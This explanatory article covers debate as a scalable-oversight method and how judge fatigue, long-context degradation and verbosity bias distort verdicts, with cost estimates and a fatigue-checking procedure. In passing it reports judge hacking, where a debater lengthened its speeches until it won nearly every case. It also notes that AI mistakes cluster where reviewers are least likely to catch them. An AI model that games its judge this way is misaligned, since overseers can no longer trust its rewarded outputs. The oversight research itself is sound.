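# Judge fatigue, long-context degradation and verbosity bias in debate judging

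## How a debate is judged and where length enters

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, reads their arguments and decides which answer is right. The verdict depends on how well the judge reads the debate, which gets harder as the text gets longer. Human judges run short of time and attention, and language models lose accuracy on long inputs. Both kinds of judge may also favor whichever side wrote more. Anyone who runs such debates has to decide how much the debaters may write and how much the judge reads, and needs a way to tell when length has swayed the verdict.

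### Why supervise by debate

Developers train many language models on human preferences. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, uses the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of rewarding the right behaviour once humans can no longer judge it efficiently. Debate is one proposed solution.

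Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate*. They began with tasks that a person can demonstrate, then moved on to tasks that a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well. They then considered answers whose flaws are too subtle for a person to find unaided. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but the alleged flaw may be spurious, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and the second a chance to answer the reply.

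Under the rules the three researchers suggested, both systems see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The method depends on the researchers' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a system trained to win should do best by telling the truth. The researchers cautioned that whether it holds in a given setting has to be tested by experiment.

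The original case for debate, in "AI safety via debate", already covered argument length. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob counters with Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply attacks the previous statement instead of listing the merits of every destination, so the debate follows a single line through a very large tree of possible arguments, and a debater who abandons that line loses. On this view, long arguments are usually long because they go down many branches.

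A second example, counting prime numbers, shows how much work this can save the judge. Alice states how many primes there are below some large number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. She splits that half again, and they continue until a single number remains. For a range of a billion numbers this takes about thirty steps, and the judge only has to add, subtract and check whether one number is prime. Irving and colleagues generalised the point with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge who can check only quickly verifiable claims could settle any question in PSPACE if the debaters play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

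In practice, judges in most experiments read the whole exchange rather than only the last disputed step. Irving and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They imagined a debate of 100 statements in which the human can follow only three at a time, and thought such a judge might make more mistakes. They also expected human judging to be too expensive for every debate, so they proposed training a model to predict the human's verdicts. This is one reason the judge in current work is often a language model.

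### What the judge sees

The judge decides from a transcript, which is all the debaters' writing that the experimenter shows the judge. A round is one turn for each debater. In some protocols, the debaters write their turns at the same time and see only earlier rounds. In others, the second debater can answer the first within the same round.

Debate can also be asymmetric, with one system proposing an answer and a critic attacking it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used this form to train a model on mathematics problems. One player wrote a solution, the other wrote a critique, and a weaker model judged whether the final answer was correct. Because a solution and a critique serve different purposes, equal length is a less obvious standard of fairness here than between two advocates.

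To test whether the opponent contributes anything, experimenters compare debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced this baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half of the time, as a deliberate worst case of ordinary training on human preferences, where a model may learn to sound right to someone who cannot check. They also let the consultant write twice as much per turn as each debater, so that the judge had the same amount to read per round in both settings. Otherwise, a better result for debate might have been due to a longer transcript.

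The usual measure of success is judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the correct answer. It requires questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not.

### A worked case

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest example of the full debate setup. Its main debater was GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 model now several generations old, so the setup is more relevant today than the scores.

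The experimenters used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction short stories, which the debaters could read but the judge could not. This gap in information stood in for the gap in ability that supervisors of future systems may face. Each question came with two answers, the correct one and the wrong one that earlier readers had rated the most tempting. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if its words matched the text. The experimenters told judges to trust only verified quotations. Without verification, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way of finding out.

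Each debate had three rounds. The two debaters could each write up to 150 words per round, for a maximum of 900 words per debate. A consultant, arguing alone, could write up to 300 words per round, so the maximum was the same. To make the advocates as persuasive as possible, the experimenters had the model draft sixteen versions of each speech and a second model pick the most convincing. The team selected 21 human judges from 30 recruits, partly for the quality of their explanations. In the final test, the judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

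| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | about 89% |

Guessing between two answers gives 50%, so the model judge did no better than chance before the debate. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between that score and the score of a model that had read the story. The human figure in the last row comes from an earlier group of readers. Khan and colleagues treated it as a lower bound because they had kept only questions that every unhurried reader answered correctly.

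Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Having an opponent seems to have made persuasive skill help judges reach the right answer, at least with these stories and with quotations that the judge could trust.

More recent results are less uniform. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater, hid no text from the judges and asked about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but did not improve with consultancy. Model judges mostly gained little. GPT-5.2 went from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers told the debaters to stay within 100 words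 per turn to hold the human judges' attention.

### Four ways for length to do harm

A person can read 900 words in a few minutes. For language models, length is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The stories that Michael and colleagues drew from the same collection averaged 27,700 characters, or 6,300 tokens. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once, including its instructions. The version of GPT-4 in their experiments had a window of 32,000 tokens, enough for about five of the stories. A 900-word transcript fits easily into any current model's context window. Transcripts of debates about a large body of code or a scientific literature may be many times longer, and a model may not use them well even if they fit.

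Judge fatigue is a decline in a human judge's care or accuracy as they spend more time judging. For example, a judge might read the third round closely in the first debate of the day but skim it in the twentieth and miss the quotation that decides the case. Inattentiveness is missing a clear argument or piece of evidence, whether or not the judge is tired. A fresh judge can miss such a quotation in the first debate by confusing two characters. A break may help a tired judge but will do little for a careless one.

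Long-context degradation is the corresponding weakness in language models. Their accuracy falls as the input grows, even when the input fits in the context window and contains the information they need. A model judge might rule correctly on a short transcript but incorrectly when the same decisive quotation is in the middle of 60,000 tokens of argument.

Verbosity bias is a preference for a longer text when its content does not justify that preference. Suppose two debaters make equally good points with equally good quotations, one in 60 words and the other in 140, and the judge keeps finding the longer version more convincing. The judge may have read every word but weighed the arguments wrongly.

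### Lost information and a tilt towards one side

Fatigue, inattentiveness and long-context degradation mostly make the judge miss information, while verbosity bias pushes the verdict toward the side that writes more.

Take a judge who is normally right 90% of the time, and suppose that tiredness reduces this judge to guessing on a tenth of the cases. Accuracy becomes

0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.86.

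Four more verdicts in every hundred are wrong, but the guesses don't inherently favour either debater, and extra judges can correct some of the errors. If three judges with 86% accuracy erred independently, their majority vote would be right about 95% of the time. Real judges gain less because they tend to err on the same difficult transcripts.

Suppose that, instead of guessing on that same tenth of cases, the judge picks the longer side regardless of its arguments. If the correct side is longer in half of those cases, accuracy is again 86%, so the accuracy figure alone cannot distinguish the two judges. But the biased judge's accuracy depends on how much each side writes. If the wrong side always writes more, the judge gets all of those cases wrong and accuracy drops to 81%. If the correct side always writes more, accuracy rises to 91%, even though the judge is no better at evaluating arguments.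 A vote among several judges does not help if they all share the bias.

If a judge favors longer speeches, debaters in training will discover it, because the judge's verdict is their reward. Random errors make that reward noisy, but under a consistent preference for length, a model that happens to write longer speeches wins more often and learns to write longer ones still. Researchers use the term judge hacking for cases like this, where the debater learns to win by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues saw it in early runs without a word limit, where the critic's speeches grew and the critic soon won on almost every problem.

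Rhetorical devices can sway human judges too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. In most debates, one side's speeches used a device such as jargon, a logical fallacy or wordiness. Overall, the devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, which accused an innocent suspect as often as the real culprit. The study included only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one model judge, so the result shows that people are susceptible but gives little indication of how often debaters would find such devices unprompted.

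Lost information and a tilt toward one side are not entirely separate problems. When a judge who is usually right 90% of the time starts to guess, the wrong side's chance of winning rises from 10% to 50%. Guessing is neutral on speaking order and length, but it helps the side that would probably have lost. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes the similar point that when people review research done by AI systems, optimisation concentrates the systems' mistakes among those the reviewers are least likely to catch. A debater with a weak case therefore has a reason to write at length even when the judge doesn't favour long speeches, because a judge who has lost track of the argument may rule in that debater's favour by chance.

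## Budgeting a human judge's time

The least a verdict can cost is the time a judge needs to read the transcript once. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults reading English silently averaged 238 words per minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. At the slower speed, a transcript of 900 words, the maximum that Khan and colleagues allowed, takes

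900 / 238 ≈ 3.8 minutes.

At the faster speed it takes about 3.5 minutes. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words per minute, so individual judges may need from three to just over five minutes.

### From reading time to judging time

Judging takes a good deal longer than reading. Khan and colleagues reported more than 1,000 hours of annotator time and 6,476 judgements across all their experiments with people, which works out at

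1,000 × 60 / 6,476 ≈ 9.3 minutes per verdict.

This estimate is rough and probably low, because the hours are a minimum and 480 of the verdicts came from judges who saw only a question and two answers. If those verdicts took no time, the average for the rest would rise to ten minutes. But the total also covers consultancies and some early debates with speeches of 300 to 350 words, which take longer to read than the final version.

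Judges spent part of the extra time on two tasks the experimenters required, which were stating how confident they were and writing an explanation of every verdict. In the interactive version, where judges could comment between rounds, they also waited 30 to 60 seconds for the debaters to produce each new round. Despite the extra wait, judges were no more accurate in interactive debates than in debates with a fixed transcript.

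The figure was similar in a second study, where sessions averaged about 11 minutes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after three rounds of argument between two copies of GPT-4o. Judges could question the debaters and had to justify their verdicts in writing. The final dataset had 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

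The table scales these figures to 10,000 verdicts. It applies the $35 an hour that Khan and colleagues paid their judges to every row.

| Basis for the estimate | Minutes per verdict | Hours for 10,000 verdicts | Cost at $35 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 900 words once | 3.8 | 630 | $22,000 |
| Average implied by Khan and colleagues | 9.3 | 1,540 | $54,000 |
| Average session in Rahman and colleagues | 11 | 1,830 | $64,000 |

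A budget based on reading speed alone would therefore be too small by a factor of two or three. It would also exaggerate the savings from shorter transcripts. Suppose a verdict takes 9.3 minutes, of which 3.8 are spent reading, and the rest doesn't depend on length. Halving the transcript to 450 words then saves 1.9 minutes, or about a fifth of the total.

### Training and extra judges

The hourly figures leave out most of the time spent finding good judges. Khan and colleagues had each of their 30 recruits judge 24 questions as training and another 24 as a test, then dropped nine of the recruits. That is 1,440 verdicts, or roughly 220 hours at the average above. This adds a little over a minute per verdict if spread over 10,000 later verdicts, but 14 minutes if spread over the 953 verdicts of the final test, which is longer than the judging itself took.

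Carro and colleagues had each participant judge only one debate, so that an earlier debate could not influence a later verdict. A programme that did the same for 10,000 verdicts would have to recruit and instruct 10,000 people.

Having several judges rule on the same question multiplies the time needed, but the gain in accuracy can justify it. When Khan and colleagues added up the confidence that different judges placed in each answer and took the answer with the higher total, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. The best result used six judges per question, which would take about 9,300 hours in total for 10,000 questions. Carro and colleagues also got their best human results from weighted voting, under which accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

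Adding judges only where the first one is unsure saves time. In the debates with fixed transcripts, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. If one judge rules on all 10,000 questions and two more rule on the 3,500 uncertain ones, the total is 17,000 verdicts, or about 2,600 hours. Three judges for every question would take about 4,600 hours. Khan and colleagues measured pooling and confidence separately, so the accuracy of this combination is unknown.

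### Letting the judge decide when to stop

These estimates assume that every debate has the same number of rounds. Michael and colleagues let the judge choose the number, so their experiment is the most useful one for thinking about the value of an additional round.

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University to serve as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. Each person judged only one question per story, to stop information leaking from one debate to another.

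The judge began each debate by stating how likely each answer seemed. Both debaters then wrote opening speeches without seeing each other's. Then the judge commented and gave new probabilities, debater A replied, then debater B, and so on. Each speech could run to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verified quotations. The judge saw the two speeches in a round only once both were ready, because the debater defending the wrong answer often took longer and the delay could have given the answer away. At each turn the judge could ask for another round or end the debate, in which case the latest probabilities became the verdict.

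The researchers collected 413 sessions, all with human judges. People argued in some of the debates and consultancies, and GPT-4 argued in the others.

| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Characters per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 1,319 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 1,004 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 1,188 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 926 |

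With human advocates, debate was more accurate and quicker. The ten-point difference in accuracy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). With GPT-4, there was no clear difference. The model was poor at finding evidence. In debates, 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters, so judges spent time on text they had already seen.

Michael and colleagues report that human debates were 68% as long as consultancies, which matches the ratio of rounds, 2.7 to 4.0. That figure overstates the saving in reading, because debaters used more of their character allowance in each round than consultants did. Multiplying rounds by characters per round gives about 3,560 characters for an average debate and 4,020 for an average consultancy, so the debate is roughly 89% as long. Debate therefore saves close to a third of a judge's time if most of that time goes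 to stopping, thinking and writing a response each round, but only about a tenth if most of it goes to reading.

Debates also varied less in length, with a standard deviation of 1.1 rounds against 2.4 for human consultancies, which makes it easier to schedule judges by the hour.

### The price of another round

If a debate could go on forever, the debaters could eventually quote the whole story, and the judge would no longer be deciding from limited information. Michael and colleagues therefore charged the judge for each round. The judge's score was

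S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability that the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Judges earned an hourly wage whatever they scored, but the researchers ranked them by average score and asked them to make it as high as possible.

The first term is zero for a judge who gave the correct answer 100%, −1 for one who said 50%, and −2 for one who said 25%. It falls steeply for a confident mistake: a judge who gave the correct answer only 1% gets −6.6. This makes honesty the best policy. A judge who is really 80% sure and says so can expect

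0.8 × log₂(0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2) ≈ −0.72.

If the same judge claims to be 95% sure, the expected score drops to −0.92, since the rare mistakes now cost so much more.

The same calculation shows when a judge should stop asking for more rounds. A calibrated judge, meaning one who is right 80% of the time when claiming to be 80% sure, has an expected score of −0.61 at 85% confidence, which is 0.11 better than at 80%. Another round lowers the score by 0.05, so a judge who expects it to raise confidence from 80% to 85% should ask for it. A judge who expects it to raise confidence only from 95% to 96% should stop, because that improves the expected score by only about 0.044.

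If a calibrated judge knew that the next round would leave them 85% sure of the same answer, they should already be 85% sure. The gain from another round therefore has to include the chance that the judge discovers a mistake and changes sides. In the first example, the numbers are consistent if the round has a 93% chance of leaving the judge 85% sure of the current favourite and a 7% chance of leaving them 85% sure of the other answer.

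| Confidence now | Confidence after another round | Gain in expected score | Worth 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 0.007 | No |
| 50% | 64% | 0.057 | Yes |
| 70% | 74% | 0.055 | Yes |
| 80% | 85% | 0.11 | Yes |
| 90% | 92% | 0.067 | Yes |
| 95% | 96% | 0.044 | No |

Under the rule, judges should stop if they are already nearly certain, or if they are undecided and learning little. Participants reached the second conclusion themselves in feedback sessions, where they advised anyone judging GPT-4 to consider ending with low confidence if the debaters were providing little information.

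Human debates moved judges towards the truth by an average of 0.09 per round on this scale, more than the 0.05 penalty for each round. In the other three settings, the average gain was 0.01 or less. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debate and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other settings. A judge who said 50% at the outset and left would have scored −1, better than the average judge in every setting except human debate.

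Michael and colleagues chose a penalty of 0.05 per round so that a judge at 90% confidence would benefit from another round if it raised their confidence by two percentage points. Anyone using the rule elsewhere should choose their own penalty. If three rounds take 9.3 minutes at $35 an hour, each round costs about $1.80. A penalty of 0.05 then implies that taking a judge from a coin flip to certainty, which raises the score by one point, is worth $36. The penalty should be lower if a wrong verdict would do more damage than that.

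### Stopping too early

A transcript that Michael and colleagues selected for comment shows how extra rounds can correct a judge's mistake. The question was why a Russian spy had sold weapons to some Cubans, and the correct answer was that he wanted scapegoats. The judge began at 50% for that answer and fell to 30% after the first round, having missed that the debater defending it had mentioned weapons. The judge then asked both debaters for specific evidence, apologised for the oversight, and moved to 60% and then 99%. The penalty for three rounds was 0.15, which made the final score −0.16. Stopping after the first round would have produced a wrong verdict and a score of −1.79.

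In another of the selected debates, the judge stopped after the first round. The question was whether a character was torn about a killing or had become wholly cold and logical. The judge moved from 50% to 70% confidence in the wrong answer and ended the debate before either debater could answer the other, remarking that this was unusual but that there would probably be no follow-up. At 70%, another round is worthwhile if it can be expected to bring confidence to 74%.

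Judges who reached the wrong verdict had often ended the debate too early. In 25% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the judge stopped after a single round. In another 8%, the judge switched sides and ended the debate at once, so neither debater could challenge the new reasoning. The equivalent figures for consultancy were 8% and 4%. Stopping early does more harm in debate because the protocol relies on each side having time to expose the other's false claims.

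These percentages describe only about 24 wrong verdicts, so they represent roughly six and two debates, respectively. If one more round had corrected all eight verdicts, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%. That is an upper limit, because many of the mistakes had more than one cause, and inattentiveness was a more common one, at 38%. Estimating the risk of stopping after one round would also require knowing how many judges did so and were right.

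Judges stopped even when their own scores gave them reason to go on. Michael and colleagues suspected that this was because the formula left out the time and effort of judging another round. A judge who finds a round tiresome in effect faces a penalty of more than 0.05 for it, and will stop sooner than the formula recommends.

Overconfidence probably contributed too. When judges in human debates claimed to be at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time. A judge who really has a 95% chance of being right gains too little from one more percentage point to justify continuing, but one whose real chance is 88% and who could reach 90% would gain 0.06 and should continue. Judges who overestimate their chance of being right will therefore stop too soon, even if they follow the rule exactly and don't mind the work.

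Michael and colleagues proposed making judges wait at least one more round after the first round and after any change of sides. They thought a stronger incentive to be correct might also work, but they tested neither remedy. The waiting rule would take little of a judge's time. A round of human debate averaged about 1,300 characters, roughly a minute's reading, and the rule adds a round only when the judge would otherwise have stopped at one of those two risky points. It also gives debaters a reason to expect that someone will have time to check what they write.

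Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at three, partly because of these results. This gives up the time that could be saved on easy cases, but it makes judging time predictable and prevents a tired judge from cutting a debate short. It can't ensure that the judge reads all three rounds with equal care.

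## Checking human judges for fatigue and inattention

A judge who misses a decisive quotation may be tired, may have lost track of a long transcript, or may have read carelessly. The wrong verdict looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ. A break won't help a judge who can't keep track of a long transcript even when fresh. That judge needs a shorter or better organised transcript.

To tell these causes apart, an experimenter has to vary how long the judge has been working independently of the transcript's length. The table gives invented accuracy figures for judges who are right 90% of the time at their best.

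| Judge | Short transcript, early in session | Long, early | Short, late | Long, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless throughout | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Overloaded by long transcripts | 90% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Tires | 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Tires, but still copes with short transcripts | 90% | 90% | 90% | 75% |

The numbers in the careless judge's row don't change, so carelessness shows up only in comparison with other judges. If an experimenter handed out short transcripts in the morning and long ones in the afternoon, the overloaded judge and the tiring judge would both fall from 90% to 80%, and the experimenter would not know which problem to fix.

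### What judges missed

Two teams tagged their judges' wrong verdicts by cause, allowing more than one cause per verdict. Michael and colleagues tagged 38% of the wrong verdicts in human debates with inattentiveness, which they defined as failing to catch a clear argument from the debater defending the correct answer. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories, and gave the same tag to 25% of wrong debate verdicts. Their definition covered misreading the debate or overlooking key evidence. Both teams used a separate tag for debates that even an attentive judge would find hard to follow, which is the closest either study comes to measuring overload. Michael and colleagues gave this tag to 4% of the wrong verdicts, and Khan and colleagues gave it to 9%.

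These percentages are based on few wrong verdicts. Michael and colleagues had about 24 in human debates, so inattentiveness accounts for nine of them and confusion for one. Khan and colleagues' figures for their final test imply roughly 490 debates and 58 wrong verdicts, of which about 15 involved inattentiveness and five a confusing debate. The difference between 38% and 25% for inattentiveness could therefore easily be chance.

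The percentages also depend on how many other mistakes judges made. Multiplying each percentage by the overall error rate gives the share of all verdicts that were wrong at least partly because the judge was inattentive.

| Setting | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong verdicts tagged with inattentiveness | Share of all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debate | 16% | 38% | 6% |
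| Michael and colleagues, human consultancy | 26% | 20% | 5% |
| Khan and colleagues, debate | 12% | 25% | 3% |
| Khan and colleagues, consultancy | 22% | 11% | 2% |

Judges were therefore about as likely to make mistakes through inattention in consultancy as in debate. Inattention accounts for a larger share of the mistakes in debate because having an opponent prevents many other mistakes, especially those caused by a consultant hiding evidence.

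None of this establishes fatigue, because neither definition refers to time. Both teams examined only wrong verdicts, so they can't tell how often judges missed an argument and still chose the right answer. They also knew the correct answer when they assigned the tags, which can make an overlooked argument seem clearer than it was to the judge.

The light workload in Khan and colleagues' final test also makes fatigue a doubtful explanation. Each judge gave about 45 verdicts over four weeks. At the 9.3 minutes per verdict estimated earlier, that is about seven hours of judging, or less than two hours a week, though some judges may have done much of it in one sitting. A full-time judge would get through about 50 such transcripts in an eight-hour day, and the error analysis does not show how accurate the last ten verdicts would be.

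Judges also differed a good deal in accuracy. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, the two best judges were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, and everyone in the better half of the group was right at least 90% of the time. If the weaker judges happened to work later in the day, average accuracy would fall in the afternoon even if nobody was tired. A check for fatigue should therefore compare each judge's late verdicts with the same judge's early ones.

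### Short speeches against long ones

Khan and colleagues tested speech length on human judges in trials before their final experiment. In one batch of 32 questions, they required speeches of 80 to 110 words in the short condition and 300 to 350 in the long one. Over three rounds, two debaters would produce 480 to 660 words in short debates and 1,800 to 2,100 in long ones. At 238 words per minute, a judge would read the short transcript in two to three minutes and the long one in about eight or nine.

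The batch produced 578 verdicts, but the written results do not give accuracy for each speech length. They give only a range of 86% to 92% for debates with fixed transcripts, across the trials and the final test. If that range covers both lengths, tripling the length of the speeches raised or lowered accuracy by at most six percentage points.

The batch was too small to show much more than that. It included consultancies as well as debates, so an even split would leave about 145 debate verdicts at each length. With accuracy near 88%, the 95% margin of error on the difference in accuracy between the two lengths would be about 7.5 points. Several judges answered each question, which widens the margin. The test could have detected a large drop in accuracy with long speeches, but not a loss of three or four points.

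Longer speeches also give the judge more evidence. A debater with 350 words can quote more of the story and answer more of the opponent's points, which could offset a loss of attention and leave accuracy unchanged. To isolate the effect of reading more text, an experimenter would have to lengthen the speeches without adding evidence, for example by padding them with repetition.

Shortly before this test, Khan and colleagues surveyed their 21 judges and received 16 replies. Nine of the 16 (56%) said that longer arguments were easier to judge, six said that length made no difference, and seven (44%) thought that more than three rounds would be useful. None usually decided after the first round. Thirteen said they relied mostly on quotations, which may be why many found longer arguments, with room for more quotations, easier to judge.

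The survey is limited because it asked what felt easy, and people can like longer text without judging it any better. The selection process also favoured careful readers, and respondents were paid by the hour, so a long transcript did not cost them money. Still, their answers count against the assumption that a shorter transcript is always easier on the judge. A very short speech can leave out context, which a judge who hasn't read the story then has to work out.

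A better display may also help judges with long transcripts. Michael and colleagues' interface listed every quotation beside the debate, in the order they appeared in the story, so that judges could see how the quotations fitted together. The researchers did not test whether the list improved accuracy.

### One debate per judge

Carro and colleagues avoided fatigue almost entirely by giving each participant only one short debate or consultancy to judge. After reading it, participants answered an attention question about an uncontroversial detail of the topic, chosen so it would not hint at either answer. The researchers excluded people who failed the question or finished suspiciously fast. They recruited about 690 people and kept 507 responses, although they also removed some at random to balance the groups.

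The 507 judgements come from five experiments, including consultancy and group discussion. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who judged one debate alone and then answered the question the debaters had argued about. Nineteen of them switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way.

Having each judge see only one debate also keeps practice from affecting the results, but it means the study can't measure fatigue across a session. The study can't show how common inattentiveness is either, because the researchers removed the people who showed the clearest signs of it. All the debates had the same word limit, so the results don't show whether 100 words held attention better than 300 would have.

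The experiment does show how often judges err without fatigue, since 42% chose the wrong answer even after a single short debate and an attention check. The topics were unfamiliar and the judges had no source text to check quotations against, so many may have read every word and found the wrong side more convincing. An attention check can't show that a judge weighed the arguments well, only that the judge noticed a detail.

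None of the three teams reports, in its main results, how accuracy changed with a verdict's position in a session. Khan and colleagues came closest to a suitable design because they randomised the order of the questions for each judge. Their roughly 490 debate verdicts would be enough to detect a difference in accuracy of about eight percentage points between early and late halves. The analysis would also need the time of each verdict, because the 40th question in a four-week batch might be the first the judge read that day.

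### Evidence from other work

Research on decision fatigue, the idea that making many decisions lowers the quality of later ones, comes mostly from courts, hospitals and finance. Its best-known result, from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), is about parole. The study divided each day of hearings into three sessions separated by food breaks. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero within each session, then returned to about 65% after a break. The sample contained more than 1,000 decisions by eight Israeli judges over 50 days, according to Columbia Business School's *how extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking* (2011).

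One objection is that the rate of favourable rulings could fall because of the order of the cases, whether or not the judges were tired. This would happen if a parole board tended to leave prisoners without lawyers until the end of a session and those prisoners had weaker applications. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, also used simulations to argue that the original study overestimated the size of the effect. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will end the session with a run of quick refusals.

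The same distortion can occur in debate judging. If judges choose when to stop for lunch, they may put off opening a 2,000-word transcript until afterwards. The last transcripts before the break will then be unusually short, so comparing verdicts from before and after lunch will confuse the effect of fatigue with the effect of length.

*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these problems. It uses data from 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where 174 nurses rated how urgently each caller needed to see someone in person. The journal accepted the analysis plan before the researchers had access to the data, so they could not try many definitions of fatigue and report only the one that showed an effect.

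The main comparison used the early afternoon, when two shifts overlapped. Morning-shift nurses had been at work for an average of 6.5 hours and had taken about 26 calls, while afternoon-shift nurses had been there for 0.6 hours and had taken about four. Both groups drew calls from the same queue in an essentially random order, so differences between callers could not explain a difference in ratings. A second comparison used busy runs of calls just before and just after a break.

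The researchers predicted that tired nurses would default to their usual rating more often and give higher ratings to be safe, but neither happened. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect. In a pilot sample, the team had found a time-of-day pattern that could have been mistaken for fatigue, but different kinds of patients call at different hours.

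The nurses' work resembles debate judging in some ways, since half of the calls lasted less than 6.6 minutes and a nurse took about 21 of them in a typical shift. But talking to a caller may hold attention better than reading does. Andersson and colleagues also measured whether ratings shifted but did not check whether each one was right, so a tired nurse who made more mistakes in both directions could have left the average unchanged.

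Other evidence points the other way. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*, published in January 2026, covers 23 articles, 13 of them from healthcare. One article analysed 605,835 earnings forecasts and found that financial analysts became less accurate, and relied more on rules of thumb, as they issued more forecasts in a day. This is more relevant to judge accuracy than parole or prescription rates are, because a forecast, like a verdict, can be right or wrong. But the study was observational, and analysts may issue the most forecasts on days when companies are hardest to predict.

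Results in medicine are mixed. The Decision Lab's *Why do we make worse decisions at the end of the day?* cites a 2025 review by Maier and colleagues of 82 healthcare studies, in which 45% of the tests showed a significant fatigue effect, far more than chance alone would produce. But Andersson and colleagues point out that few studies in this field fix their analysis in advance, which makes positive results easier to find. Organisers of debate judging therefore have to measure whether accuracy falls late in the day.

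### A checking procedure

The first step is to randomise the order of cases separately for each judge, with short and long transcripts spread evenly over the session. Judges should not be able to skip a transcript or save it for later. Break times should be set in advance, and judges should finish any case they have started before taking a break.

Logging when the judge opens each transcript, gives a verdict and takes a break can help detect fatigue and inattention. If judges control the number of rounds, that number is also worth logging, since a tired judge may end debates sooner. A judge who decides on a 900-word transcript after one minute has probably not read all of it, but a gradual change in speed is harder to interpret. Judges may speed up because they are skimming or because they have had practice, and tired judges may slow down because they need to reread. Timing is therefore a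 reason to check accuracy, which still needs to be measured directly.

Measuring accuracy requires cases whose answers the organiser knows. These should look like the rest and appear throughout the session. The number needed in each group, early and late, is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ is early accuracy and p₂ is late accuracy. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A fall from 88% to 78% requires about 220 early and 220 late verdicts, which at 9.3 minutes and $35 an hour take 68 hours and cost about $2,400. A fall from 88% to 83% requires about 770 in each group, or 240 hours and $8,400. In a programme of 10,000 verdicts, planting known answers in 5% of the cases would be enough for the first test but not the second.

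Questions with known answers are usually easier or older, so a judge may handle them well while struggling with the real ones. Agreement between judges is a second check, and it needs no answer key. When Khan and colleagues selected their judges, they removed the quarter who agreed least with the others, along with anyone whose explanations were poor. They later found that ranking the recruits by agreement gave much the same order as ranking them by accuracy. A drop in a judge's agreement with colleagues over the day is a warning sign, but agreement won't reveal a mistake when all the judges fall for the same bad argument.

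Giving a judge the same case twice helps separate changes in the judge from differences between cases, but people remember what they have read. Khan and colleagues never gave a judge the same question twice. It is safer to give the same transcript to two judges, one early in the session and the other late. This should be done for many transcripts, with the two judges swapping positions for half of them, so that the early and late judgments cover identical debates. If a judge does see a transcript again, it should be weeks later and with the order of the answers switched.

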